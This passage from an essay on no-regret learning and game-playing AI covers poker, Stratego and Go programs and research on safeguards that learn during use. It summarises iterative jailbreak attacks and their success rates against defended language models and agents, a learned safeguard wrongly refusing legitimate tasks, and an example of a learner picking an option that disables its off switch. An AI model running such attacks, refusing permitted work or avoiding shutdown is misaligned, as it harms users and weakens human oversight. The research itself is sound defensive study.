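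Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, who shared a $200,000 prize pool. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of the four. Treating the hands as independent gives a p-value of 0.0002. They were not fully independent, because both sides changed their play during the match, but such a large margin is unlikely to be luck.

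### Safe without adapting

Poker programs do nearly all their regret minimisation in self-play before the match, so their play is not a good demonstration of learning against a live opponent. During the match, a program mostly follows a fixed strategy that chooses actions at random with set probabilities. It may calculate that strategy in more detail as a hand develops, but it doesn't need to learn its opponent's habits.

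As with multiplicative weights, averaging the strategies from all rounds gives a near-minimax strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. This strategy is safe even against an opponent who has studied it for years. If each copy of the program finishes self-play with an average regret of at most ε, the expected result of its average strategy is at most 2ε a hand worse than the value of the game.

A live learner's guarantee gives it little protection in the first rounds, while it is still learning from its losses. A strategy prepared in self-play has the same protection from the first hand onward. It doesn't exploit an opponent's habits, but poker players still lose to it when they make moves that are bad against any sensible strategy. Preparing it also requires knowing the rules and both players' payoffs, while multiplicative weights requires neither.

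The poker results therefore provide little evidence about how well live learning works against experts. They are more relevant to the claim that a robust system has to keep adapting, because Libratus adapted only slightly, by adding replies to a few bet sizes each night, and a later program didn't adapt at all.

### Six players

Brown and Sandholm (2019) built the later program, Pluribus, for six-player no-limit hold'em. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. Pluribus searches for better strategies during a hand, but it ignores how its opponents have played in earlier hands.

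CFR still keeps regret low in self-play with six players, but the proof that its average strategy is safe no longer works. In a two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss, but with six players, one player's mistake may benefit a third player instead of Pluribus. Even an exact equilibrium strategy might not be safe. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player chooses a different equilibrium, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

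The evidence for Pluribus therefore comes from play. In the main test, it played five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won over $1 million. Over 10,000 hands in 12 days, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) a hand, with a standard error of 25 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.028. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The copies won 32 mbb a hand on average (p = 0.014), although Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant.

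The Pluribus results are weaker evidence than the Libratus match. The margins are only about two standard errors above zero, even after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck, and the professionals had fewer hands to find a weakness. The copies also couldn't deliberately collude, so the second test doesn't show how Pluribus would fare against players working together.

### Go, Stratego and other games

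Go has only two players, but KataGo's self-play came with no bound on its exploitability. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy, but KataGo's training left it open to the ring attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested further defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers almost every time, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched very deeply. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched less. The researchers also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and it lost to the same type of ring attack.

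The contrast with poker is real for Cepheus, because Bowling and colleagues calculated its exploitability directly. It is less clear for Libratus, which played against four professionals. They probably searched for weaknesses much less thoroughly than a network trained to find them would, and nobody can compute the exploitability of a strategy for the full no-limit game.

Programs beat top players in StarCraft 2 and Dota 2, but those players learned to beat the programs with experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may have happened because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Newer results show that a program can do well against adapting experts without such a guarantee.

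The strongest evidence comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program named Ataraxos by self-play for a few thousand dollars. The program uses a neural network, which they trained without counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Training shifted the network's probabilities towards moves that led to wins, while a penalty pulled them back towards random play. The penalty and the size of the updates started large and shrank together, which stopped the strategy from cycling. When the penalty shrank too fast, the network's play lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

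Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves and updates its probabilities once more. For a single decision, this update is close to multiplicative weights with an added pull towards a reference strategy.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more titles than any other player. The match was spread over three weeks so that he could prepare between games, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. He earned $100 for every win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. If the games were independent, a player no better than Niemeijer would have had less than a 0.03% chance of doing so well. Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were not independent, because he kept changing his approach. At the 2025 world championship, the program won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

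They also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side and requires more bluffing. This version won all four of its 50-game matches against three players, each a two-time world champion.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used a simpler method for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. They rewarded their network only for winning or losing and trained it for seven days on four graphics processors. They deployed an average of the network's parameters over training, which consistently played better than the latest network. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, and it ranked first in every weekly table during two months on the public ladder.

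These matches show that a fixed, randomised strategy can withstand experts who adapt to it, even in games much too large for CFR to solve completely. They don't rule out a weakness like KataGo's, because playing humans is a much less thorough test than training an adversary to beat the strategy. The method also depends on practising in an accurate simulation of the contest. Sokota and colleagues expect it to work for decision problems where people can build a fast, accurate simulator. This is possible for Stratego because the rules cover everything an opponent may do.

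## Attacks outside the learner's model, and who revises it

Smugglers, unlike Stratego players, have no rulebook that limits their moves. The customs program's regret bound applies to a model with ten lanes, a loss of 1 for each missed load, and an hourly report of which lane the smuggler used. A smuggler can win by doing something the model leaves out.

No action on the program's list was a good response to the tunnel under the border. An opponent can also win while the program's records look excellent. Suppose that every hour the smuggler sends a van of cheap cigarettes through lane 3 and a car full of heroin through lane 7. The people who set up the program expected one load an hour, and the hourly report mentions only the cigarettes. The program soon sends the team to lane 3 almost every time. Over 10,000 hours, the team misses about 54 vans on average, so its regret is about half the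 guaranteed maximum of 107. Nearly all the heroin gets through, although a team that always searched lane 7 would have caught every car.

A short calculation shows how far the guarantee depends on the records. Let cₜ(i) be the real cost of action i in round t, let ℓₜ(i) be the recorded loss, and suppose the two never differ by more than dₜ. The learner's real total is then at most Σₜ dₜ above its recorded total, and the best action's real total is at most Σₜ dₜ below its recorded one. So

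Real regret ≤ recorded regret + 2 Σₜ dₜ.

Records that are off by at most 0.01 add at most 0.02 a round to the bound. If only the heroin matters, the records for lanes 3 and 7 are off by 1 every hour. The bound then exceeds 20,000, which is twice the number of cars, so it guarantees nothing.

Foresight would not help a learner that sees only these records, because they are the same whether or not the heroin exists. The evidence has to come from elsewhere. A system with open-ended goals might think of checking street prices, but the inspectors' own searches also provide evidence. Before the program settles on lane 3, they search lane 7 about six times in the early hours and find heroin there. The program has nowhere to record it, but anyone who reads the inspectors' reports will know that the model is wrong.

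### Separating development from use

Drexler separates learning from use, so a translation program can stay fixed while a separate process builds its successor. That process can use far more time and computing power than any single translation would justify, and it can pool experience from many copies of the system. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. A fixed product is also easier to test before release. Drexler treats feedback from use and later upgrades as ordinary parts of development.

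This separation suggests a middle position in the dispute about robustness. A bounded learner handles whatever the opponent does within the current model, and people, helped by other tools, revise the model when it stops fitting. At the customs post, they might add a search for tunnels to the list of actions or count heroin in the loss. Libratus's overnight repairs followed a similar pattern, although the program chose which bet sizes to add. Drexler was writing about AI development in general, so applying his separation to a no-regret learner extends his argument.

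Revising the model adds little to the learner's hourly regret. An eleventh action raises the bound on regret over 10,000 hours from 107 to about 110. If the agency revises the model every 30 days and the learner starts afresh each time, the bounds for the separate periods add up to about 400, or 0.04 an hour. Delay can do far more harm, because a smuggler who finds a new trick just after a revision may get 720 loads through before the next one.

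One objection is that the development process is itself the persistent pursuit in question, because it looks for new threats, changes its methods and continues for as long as there are smugglers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, discusses a similar objection that AI services in general, together, look like one generally intelligent agent. Drexler holds that a system of many agents differs in structure from a single agent and need not maximise any one measure of success.

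A more practical reply is to divide the process into bounded tasks and have people decide what happens between them. Drexler argues that designing an AI system for a bounded task is also a bounded task if the designer has fixed computing resources and a short deadline. At the customs post, one tool might spend an hour each month comparing seizures with street prices. If they don't match, the head of the post decides whether to investigate. Another tool then has a day to suggest changes to the model, the head picks one, and a third tool tests it on old records. Each tool stops when its task is done. The agency holds the persistent aim, as do the people who choose the strategy in Drexler's answer to the competitive argument.

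This reply is weakest on the task of suggesting changes. A tool that can foresee tunnels may need the wide-ranging search that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A deadline limits how long the tool searches but not what it proposes, so the head of the post must be able to tell a good proposal from a harmful one.

The other difficulty is speed. Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow AI research, because people can set its objectives and watch for danger without taking part in every step. However, this argument is about basic research, which has no direct effect on the world. He expects many applications to need repeated development with extensive human involvement. Revising a defence already in use is an application, so the people in charge will be tempted to automate the revisions.

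### Safeguards that keep learning

Some safeguards for language models already do this. They are meant to stop a model from carrying out harmful requests, including disguised ones, and from obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. A fixed safeguard has the same problem as KataGo, since attackers can keep trying until something works. Shah objected to Drexler that the main worry is systems that learn or plan while in use, and these safeguards, unlike fixed ones, do learn in use.

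Three recent designs differ in what they learn from and how hard their developers tested them. None relies on a regret bound. The standard bound for gradient methods requires convex losses and accurate feedback about them, and a neural network that learns from another program's judgements generally meets neither condition.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model. A detector measures how far a prompt lies from the filter's training examples, and an unusual prompt triggers a small update. The researchers compared the filter with Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta. In a preliminary test, Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts when they were disguised in one unfamiliar way.

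The main test used ten known types of attack. AdaptiveGuard usually needed two updates to reach its best performance against each type, while Llama Guard needed four with the same updating method. A single copy that learned all ten types one after another blocked every test prompt. But the attackers never responded to the updates, and the learning tests included only the 992 of 1,050 prompts that the detector had recognised as unusual. The results therefore show fast learning of fixed attacks, which is much easier than keeping up with an opponent that adapts.

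It is also unclear how often the filters block harmless requests after the updates, because Yang and colleagues give no separate figure for wrongly blocked prompts. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that the filter catches with the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard scored 85% on ordinary prompts and Llama Guard scored 80%. The test set contained 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones, so by the usual definition of F1, a filter that blocked everything would also score 80%.

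Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, tested their safeguard against attackers that adapt. A small model rewrites each prompt to make its purpose clearer before the main model sees it. If the main model refuses, the safeguard treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that the main model is more likely to refuse similar prompts. Attackers tend to send many variations of one prompt, so the safeguard also damps repeated adjustments in the same direction. Removing this damping weakened the defence more than removing any other part the researchers tested.

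The attackers rewrote their prompts in response to the defended system's answers, while the defence kept updating. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with no defence, they succeeded 62–73% of the time, depending on the attack method. The best rival defence against each method cut this to 45–56%. The new rewriter cut it to 40–47% when it stayed fixed and 23–33% when it kept learning. On Meta's Llama 3, learning lowered the rate from 45–62% to 30–36%. Learning during use clearly helped, but the attackers still succeeded with a quarter to a third of their requests.

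To check whether the defence made answers to harmless questions worse, Kaneko and colleagues compared them with reference answers using perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-4o mini scored 6.8 with no defence, 5.7 with the fixed rewriter and 5.9 with the learning one. Both rewriters improved the answers overall, the learning one slightly less. These scores don't measure how many harmless requests the system refused.

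This safeguard has a gap like the one the heroin smuggler used. It learns only from prompts that the main model refuses, so it learns nothing from a successful attack. It can still improve because attackers usually collect many refusals before they succeed. If the main model mistakenly refuses a harmless request, the safeguard also counts that request as harmful. Replaying old harmless requests during the updates should limit the damage.

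### Learning from successful attacks

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, take the opposite approach with a system that learns from successful attacks. It protects an AI agent that can use tools, such as a program that handles email or edits code. After each task, an AI judge reads a record of the agent's actions. If the judge finds harm, the system writes rules that describe the warning signs and the right response. It merges similar rules and adds broader ones that cover whole families of attack. The agent sees the few most relevant rules at the start of later tasks, while its underlying model stays the same.

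The researchers used two automated attackers, called A and B here, that had a fixed number of attempts to refine their prompts against the defended agent. They compared the system with four existing defences, including Llama Guard. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which the attackers succeeded.

| Agent's model | Attacker | No defence | Best existing defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
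| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | A | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | A | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | B | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | A | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | B | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The advantage over existing defences is large for DeepSeek's model but only two or three percentage points for Kimi K3. With DeepSeek's model, showing the agent earlier successful attacks cut A's success rate from 98% to 42%. Generalising those attacks into rules lowered it to 28%, and organising the rules lowered it to 18%.

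Le and colleagues measured wrong refusals more directly than the other two groups. They gave the agent a fixed set of rules learned from attacks and tested it on harmless requests. Wrong refusals rose from 0% to 5.1% on one benchmark and from 2.4% to 4% on another. Letting the system keep learning during harmless work lowered the agent's score on the first benchmark a little further. Some legitimate tasks include steps that look harmful in isolation, such as paying an investigator through an anonymous website. The judge sometimes marked these as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

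This system goes further than multiplicative weights because it uses a fixed routine to add new responses to its list, instead of only choosing among old ones. In one series of 1,424 coding tasks, the judge found harm in 96, and the system turned these into 23 rules. So at least part of revising a model doesn't require an open-ended goal, although it does draw on a large language model's broad knowledge. Le and colleagues warn that the rules may fail against attacks very unlike earlier ones. The system also can't revise the definition of harm, which people wrote into the judge's instructions, and it learns nothing from harm that the judge misses.

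The design keeps some of Drexler's separation, since the agent can't change its rules during a task. Another experiment suggests that longer gaps between revisions might be acceptable. Attacker B succeeded against GLM-5.2 in 23.4% of cases with no defence and in 9.4% when the system kept learning. When learning stopped after the first 100 harmful requests, the rate was 13.4%, so the fixed rules provided about 10 of the 14 percentage points of improvement. The attacker could keep trying against those fixed rules, but a more patient attacker might have found more gaps. No person approved the revisions in any of the three studies, so the studies provide no evidence about how well human approval, which is part of the intermediate position, works.

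### When one failure costs too much

Le and colleagues set out to minimise the share of tasks that end in harm, while keeping the agent nearly as useful as it was without a defence. If yₜ is 1 when task t ends in harm and 0 otherwise, this share is

(1/T) Σₜ yₜ.

It counts a rude email and an emptied bank account equally. It can also understate the risk from an attacker who needs only one success. Attacker B succeeded with 7.8% of harmful requests against the defended DeepSeek agent. If an attacker had 30 different ways to profit, each with an independent 7.8% chance of working, at least one would work 91% of the time.

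Giving worse failures a higher loss helps less than one might expect. Suppose a bomb does as much damage as 10,000 ordinary loads of contraband. To keep every loss between 0 and 1, the customs program must count a bomb as 1 and an ordinary load as 0.0001. The 10,000 ordinary loads then add up to a loss of 1, but the bound on regret is still 107. That is too loose to usefully limit ordinary smuggling, and it doesn't rule out a hundred bombs.

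A learner that improves through its failures has to fail first. In one run of 100 harmful requests against Le and colleagues' system, ten attacks succeeded, mainly near the start, before the system had written many rules. That may be acceptable if the attacks produce offensive text. If an attack could do permanent damage, the agent needs protection before the first attempt, as a learner does when some moves are irreversible. A bank could require a person to approve every payment above a set amount, whatever the agent's average record. Le and colleagues also warn against treating their system as a safety guarantee or a replacement for human oversight where the stakes are high.

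Their system can also start with rules from attacks that developers staged beforehand, so the first failures happen in a test, without real money. Drexler recommends this kind of testing before release, but it protects the agent only from attacks that resemble the ones the testers tried.

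## Do general-purpose agents do better against adaptive opponents?

A general-purpose agent might foresee attacks that neither the testers nor a fixed update rule would catch. But the lower bounds on regret still apply to it, however well it plans, because they hold for every algorithm that plays the same game with the same information.

In matching pennies, the opponent can make 2^T different sequences of guesses over T rounds. Averaged over all of them, every player loses exactly T/2 rounds, the same as its expected loss against an opponent who guesses by coin toss. A player that loses less than half the rounds against some sequences must therefore lose more than half against others. An agent can do better than this average only if it correctly predicts which sequences are more likely, or if it acts outside the game, for example by stealing a copy of the opponent's program.

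### What a wrong prediction costs

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0, always playing paper against this player averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. The minimax strategy, which plays each move with equal probability, averages 0.

An opponent modeller might choose moves uniformly at random for 100 rounds while it counts the other player's moves, then always play the best reply to the frequencies so far. If the opponent's bias is real, the modeller earns about 225 over the whole game. But the opponent may be faking the bias to make the modeller predictable. From round 201, it could calculate the modeller's next move and play whatever beats it. The modeller would have earned about 25 by then, and would lose all 800 remaining rounds.

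Multiplicative weights does nearly as well against the real bias and far better against the bait. Its bound on expected regret here is about 47, twice the usual figure because payoffs range from −1 to 1. The best single move in hindsight always earns at least 0, the value of the game.

| Player | Real bias | Bait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixes evenly | 0 | 0 |
| Plays the best reply to its model | about 225 | about −775 |
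| Multiplicative weights | at least 203 | at least −47 |

An agent that models its opponent has a bigger advantage when the opponent follows a pattern. If the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, repeating any one move gives a net score of zero over the cycle, so a learner can have no regret and still score zero. An agent that spots the cycle wins every round. People who write programs for this game face the same trade-off between predicting opponents and staying unpredictable. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* describes programs that won 60–65% of their matches against other people's entries, and the top programs won close to 80%. Prediction evidently helps when most of the competing programs are predictable.

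### Exploiting an opponent safely

McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, pointed out that many opponent modellers can do arbitrarily badly against opponents they can't model. They proposed using only strategies that can lose at most ε relative to a safe value, and adjusting ε during play. Twenty years later, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, still described existing methods as often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive opponents.

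*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. In Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm's approach, the player risks only what it has already won. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2015 work as balancing exploitation against a safety allowance that depends on the history of the match.

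One such rule keeps a balance k, which starts at zero. If the value of the game is v, each round goes as follows.

1. Choose the mixed strategy that does best against the model of the opponent, among those whose worst-case expected payoff is at least v − k.
2. After the opponent moves, calculate u, the expected payoff of that mixed strategy against the actual move.
3. Add u − v to the balance.

The first step ensures that u is at least v − k, so the balance never falls below zero. After T rounds, the expected payoffs sum to vT plus the balance, so their total is at least vT. The rule uses expected payoffs rather than actual ones because a lucky streak would otherwise look like winnings that the player could safely risk.

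In rock-paper-scissors, this rule never lets a player depart from even mixing. Even mixing earns exactly 0 against every move, so the balance stays at zero, and any other mixture has a worst case below zero. For the rule to allow anything else, the opponent would have to make mistakes that lose against a safe strategy. If the opponent failed to show a hand in 10% of rounds and lost 1 each time, the even mixer would have a balance of about 10 after 100 rounds. It could then play paper for ten rounds without its expected total falling below zero, even if the opponent played scissors every time.

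Even the safe value is hard to find in large games. Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for full-size poker, so Jeary and Turrini measure safety against the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate strategy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) instead lets every strategy, including those played just to gather information, fall short of a prepared strategy's guarantee by up to a set amount, which could recur in every hand. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* offers a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Its method keeps a set of strategies that probably includes the opponent's actual one, and it works in rock-paper-scissors.

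A player that can accept a small loss can instead run multiplicative weights with two advisers, the modeller and the even mixer. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected total is at most about 37 below that of the better adviser. If the modeller spots the cycle after ten rounds, the player can expect to earn at least about 950. If the bias is bait, its expected loss is at most about 37. The modeller could be a general-purpose AI system of any complexity, but the cap on losses comes from the simple algorithm that weights the two advisers.

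### Regret in language models

These calculations don't show how well real general-purpose agents predict opponents or how easily opponents deceive them. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and several weaker language models. In each round they gave the model the past losses of every action and asked it for a mixed strategy, without telling it to minimise regret. They also ran tuned versions of two standard no-regret algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader.

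When the losses were random or followed a trend, the models' regret usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes beat both algorithms. The results were similar when several copies of a model played each other in six standard games and 100 randomly generated ones. The models' explanations of their choices mentioned adding up or averaging past results and choosing partly at random, much as the algorithms do.

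The algorithms did better than GPT-4o in the longest tests. Over 500 rounds of uniformly random losses, estimated regret grew like T^0.85 for GPT-4o, T^0.60 for multiplicative weights and T^0.52 for following the noisy leader. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4o only each action's total loss, which may have held it back. In another test, where losses alternated between two actions and then settled on one, GPT-4 did better than both algorithms when it saw the full history and much worse than both when it saw only the totals. Totals omit the order of events, which is also why a leader can manipulate mean-based learners.

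GPT-4 also did well on a sequence that defeats follow the leader, because it noticed that the better action alternated. It did badly when the researchers added noise to the pattern, and against an opponent that put a loss of 10 on whichever action the model made likelier and 0 on the other. A player that gives one action a probability of 0.8 loses an average of 8 a round to this opponent, while the better fixed action loses an average of at most 5. In 20 runs of each test, the researchers couldn't rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

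GPT-4 resembled the rock-paper-scissors modeller, which gains by exploiting patterns but loses to an opponent that reacts to its predictions. That result is about models several generations old. In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar wrote in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* that off-the-shelf language models still struggle with simple repeated decisions, but they cite tests from 2024 and 2025, which don't show how models from late 2026 would do.

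### Training on regret

Park and colleagues also trained small networks to minimise regret directly, and these networks kept regret low in both tests that GPT-4 failed. Park and Ozdaglar analysed this kind of training for a single layer of attention, the component that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. The training loss was the square of the network's regret on random sequences. They proved that this loss has a stationary point at which the network runs multiplicative weights with a learning rate that shrinks roughly like 1/√T, as it should. At a stationary point, small changes to the network's weights make no first-order difference to the loss.

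The proof doesn't show that training will end up there, so they also trained networks from random starting weights, with three actions and 20 rounds. The trained networks came close to matching the algorithm. On average, moving 2.7% of the probability from some actions to others would have made the two match.

A second network had one attention unit per action and a final step that combined their outputs as the Blum–Mansour method does. Park and Ozdaglar trained it on swap regret and had copies play a weighted form of rock-paper-scissors. They measured the most a player could gain per round by replacing one of its actions with another. After 20 rounds, this gain was 0.063 for the trained network, 0.062 for the classical Blum–Mansour algorithm and 0.111 for a player that always gave each action equal probability. Without a correction to the scale of its learned weights, the network's figure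 was 0.097.

Training therefore reproduced the known algorithm without improving on it, partly because the researchers built much of the algorithm's structure into the network and the network was far too small to learn anything like a theory of its opponent.

### Agents that predict the other player

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied agents that do have such a theory. The agent assigns a probability to each strategy the other player might be following, draws one strategy according to those probabilities, and plays the best reply to it for the rest of the game. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, relying on a single draw lowers the agent's expected payoff, judged by its own beliefs, by at most one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If the agent gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, this limit is 1 − 0.81 −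 0.01 = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

Kang proves that if all the players reason this way, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem requires each player's list of possible strategies to include the one the other player is using. It also excludes games like rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, where no pair of fixed moves is stable and being predictable does the most harm. The regret bound for multiplicative weights holds without either condition.

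Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a market where a seller can pass off bad goods as good. Two copies of the model played at least 200 rounds, and each game had 20 runs. The copies either chose moves directly, predicted the other's next move and replied to it, or used the full method, in which the model named a strategy the other player might be following and a program simulated several replies to it.

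By rounds 190–200, almost every pair had settled on moves consistent with some equilibrium, such as constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Kang then described a cooperative strategy to the models and told them to expect the other player to follow it. Pairs using the full method followed the cooperative path in at least 99.5% of late rounds in every game, and the other pairs never did. When the players had to infer their payoffs from noisy results, the rate was 73–79% for pairs using the full method and at most 15% for the others.

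Kang did not run a no-regret algorithm, but the prisoner's dilemma allows a rough comparison. Each player scored 3 a round under mutual cooperation and 0 under mutual defection, and two learners that minimise external regret would end up defecting. Looking beyond the next move therefore added about 3 a round. The agents had help, though, because the prompt specified the strategy to expect and the other player was a copy using the same method. None faced an opponent that was trying to deceive it.

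Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, tested prediction in two negotiation games played in ordinary language. In one, a seller whose product cost 43 to make bargained with a buyer who could pay up to 63, and neither knew the other's limit. In the other, two agents traded goods they valued differently. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played the first game 20 times with a record of earlier rounds, their results mostly did not improve.

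The method adds a second model that reads the earlier negotiations and imitates the opponent. The agent generates five approaches, simulates the rest of the negotiation for each, and picks the one with the best simulated result. The agent's estimate of an offer's value is off by at most the sum of the second model's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. If that model's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points in each of four turns, the estimate is off by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

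The researchers tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model playing two roles in each game. The method raised the average reward over plain prompting in all 12 cases and beat every alternative in 11, though some margins were much smaller than the uncertainty from ten runs. Letting the model think for longer lowered the average reward in four of the eight cases where they tried it.

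The method borrows its structure from smooth fictitious play, a form of following the noisy leader, but that algorithm's no-regret guarantee doesn't carry over to simulated conversations. Liu and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of using language models. They could have had Exp3 choose among the seven negotiating styles they tested, such as "cunning" and "fairness valuing". Over 20 negotiations, however, Exp3's regret bound would be about 23 when the largest possible regret is 20, so it would guarantee nothing. In a contest this short, a model that starts with a good deal of information about how people bargain has a clear advantage over an algorithm that starts with none.

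### Shaping an opponent that learns

An agent can also change how its opponent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, with reinforcement learning. One copy, the opponent, updated after every 20-round game to raise its score in that game. The other, the shaper, saw a count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, to raise its total across all five. The trained pairs then played 100 games.

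| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The figures are average payoffs per round over five training runs, or ten for the ordinary learners in chicken. In chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve.

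The opponents were ordinary reinforcement learners, and the researchers didn't test a no-regret algorithm. Multiplicative weights, which stores only two numbers in these games, would have withstood an attack that beat a model with two billion parameters. In matching pennies, if it had run through all 2,000 rounds of the final test, it would have lost at most about 0.03 a round on average, whatever the shaper did. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would soon have defected and held the shaper to a payoff of about 1.

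No-regret learning would not have helped much in chicken, because a driver who always goes straight teaches any no-regret learner to swerve. The shaper's score of 2.98 is roughly what a driver earns by going straight against a learner that swerves. Shaping can also benefit both sides. In a stag hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after the large animal, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, and a shaper raised both players' averages to 3.96.

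The model was small and chose single-word moves without reasoning first. A stronger model might notice what the shaper was doing. The shaper's advantage came mostly from its longer time horizon, since giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not alone produce the same effect. But that horizon was only five games, or 100 rounds.

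## Does a no-regret learner pursue a goal?

Someone who believes that robustness requires goals can accept every guarantee for multiplicative weights and reply that the algorithm itself pursues a goal in a small way. It has a loss to reduce, and it keeps updating its weights no matter what the opponent does. On this view, the algorithm's success supports the belief that robustness requires goals.

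Whether the reply is right depends on what counts as a goal. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares equates wanting an outcome with reliably reaching it despite obstacles. The customs program meets this standard if the outcome is low regret, which it reaches against every smuggler, but not if the outcome is little smuggling, because it does nothing about a tunnel.

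Under the causal test proposed in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice heads left or right to find cheese, and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right finds it 70% of the time. The mouse is an agent if it learns to head left when the cheese is moved so that heading right works only 30% of the time. A thermostat fails the test because it would keep running a heater that had been rewired to cool the house. A neural network generally fails too once training ends, but the network together with its training process passes.

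Multiplicative weights passes because it never stops learning. In the mouse's place, it would shift towards the left over repeated trials. But this is a modest kind of agency. Kenton and colleagues contrast it with Ngo's much stronger sense of "goal-directed", which includes self-awareness and planning.

### What the learner has and lacks

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* lists three parts of planning that a thermostat lacks: predicting consequences, searching for actions with preferred consequences, and learning from what happens. Of the three, multiplicative weights has only learning. It draws an action according to its weights without predicting what the action will lead to.

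Adding the same amount c to every action's loss in a round multiplies each of the learner's weights by exp(−ηc), and this factor cancels when the learner divides by the sum of the weights. The learner's probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the actions' losses within each round, so an action gets no credit for lowering all later losses equally.

Suppose the smuggler chooses among the ten lanes at random, so searching any lane misses 90% of loads. The customs program's eleventh option is to spend the hour installing a camera. That hour's load gets through, but the camera lowers the miss rate in every lane to 80% from then on. Installing has a loss of 1 each time, while searching a lane has an average loss of 0.9 before the installation and 0.8 after it. The program therefore learns to avoid installing cameras. A planner that looked three hours ahead would install one,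 because its expected loss would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 instead of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7.

The program has no reason to avoid being switched off either. If a twelfth option disabled the off switch and used up the hour's search, it would also have a loss of 1. The running totals cover only hours the program has already worked, so they don't include the hours it would gain by staying on. The program might still choose this option by chance, with a probability of one in twelve in the first hour, so people should leave such options off the list.

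### The dispute over chess programs

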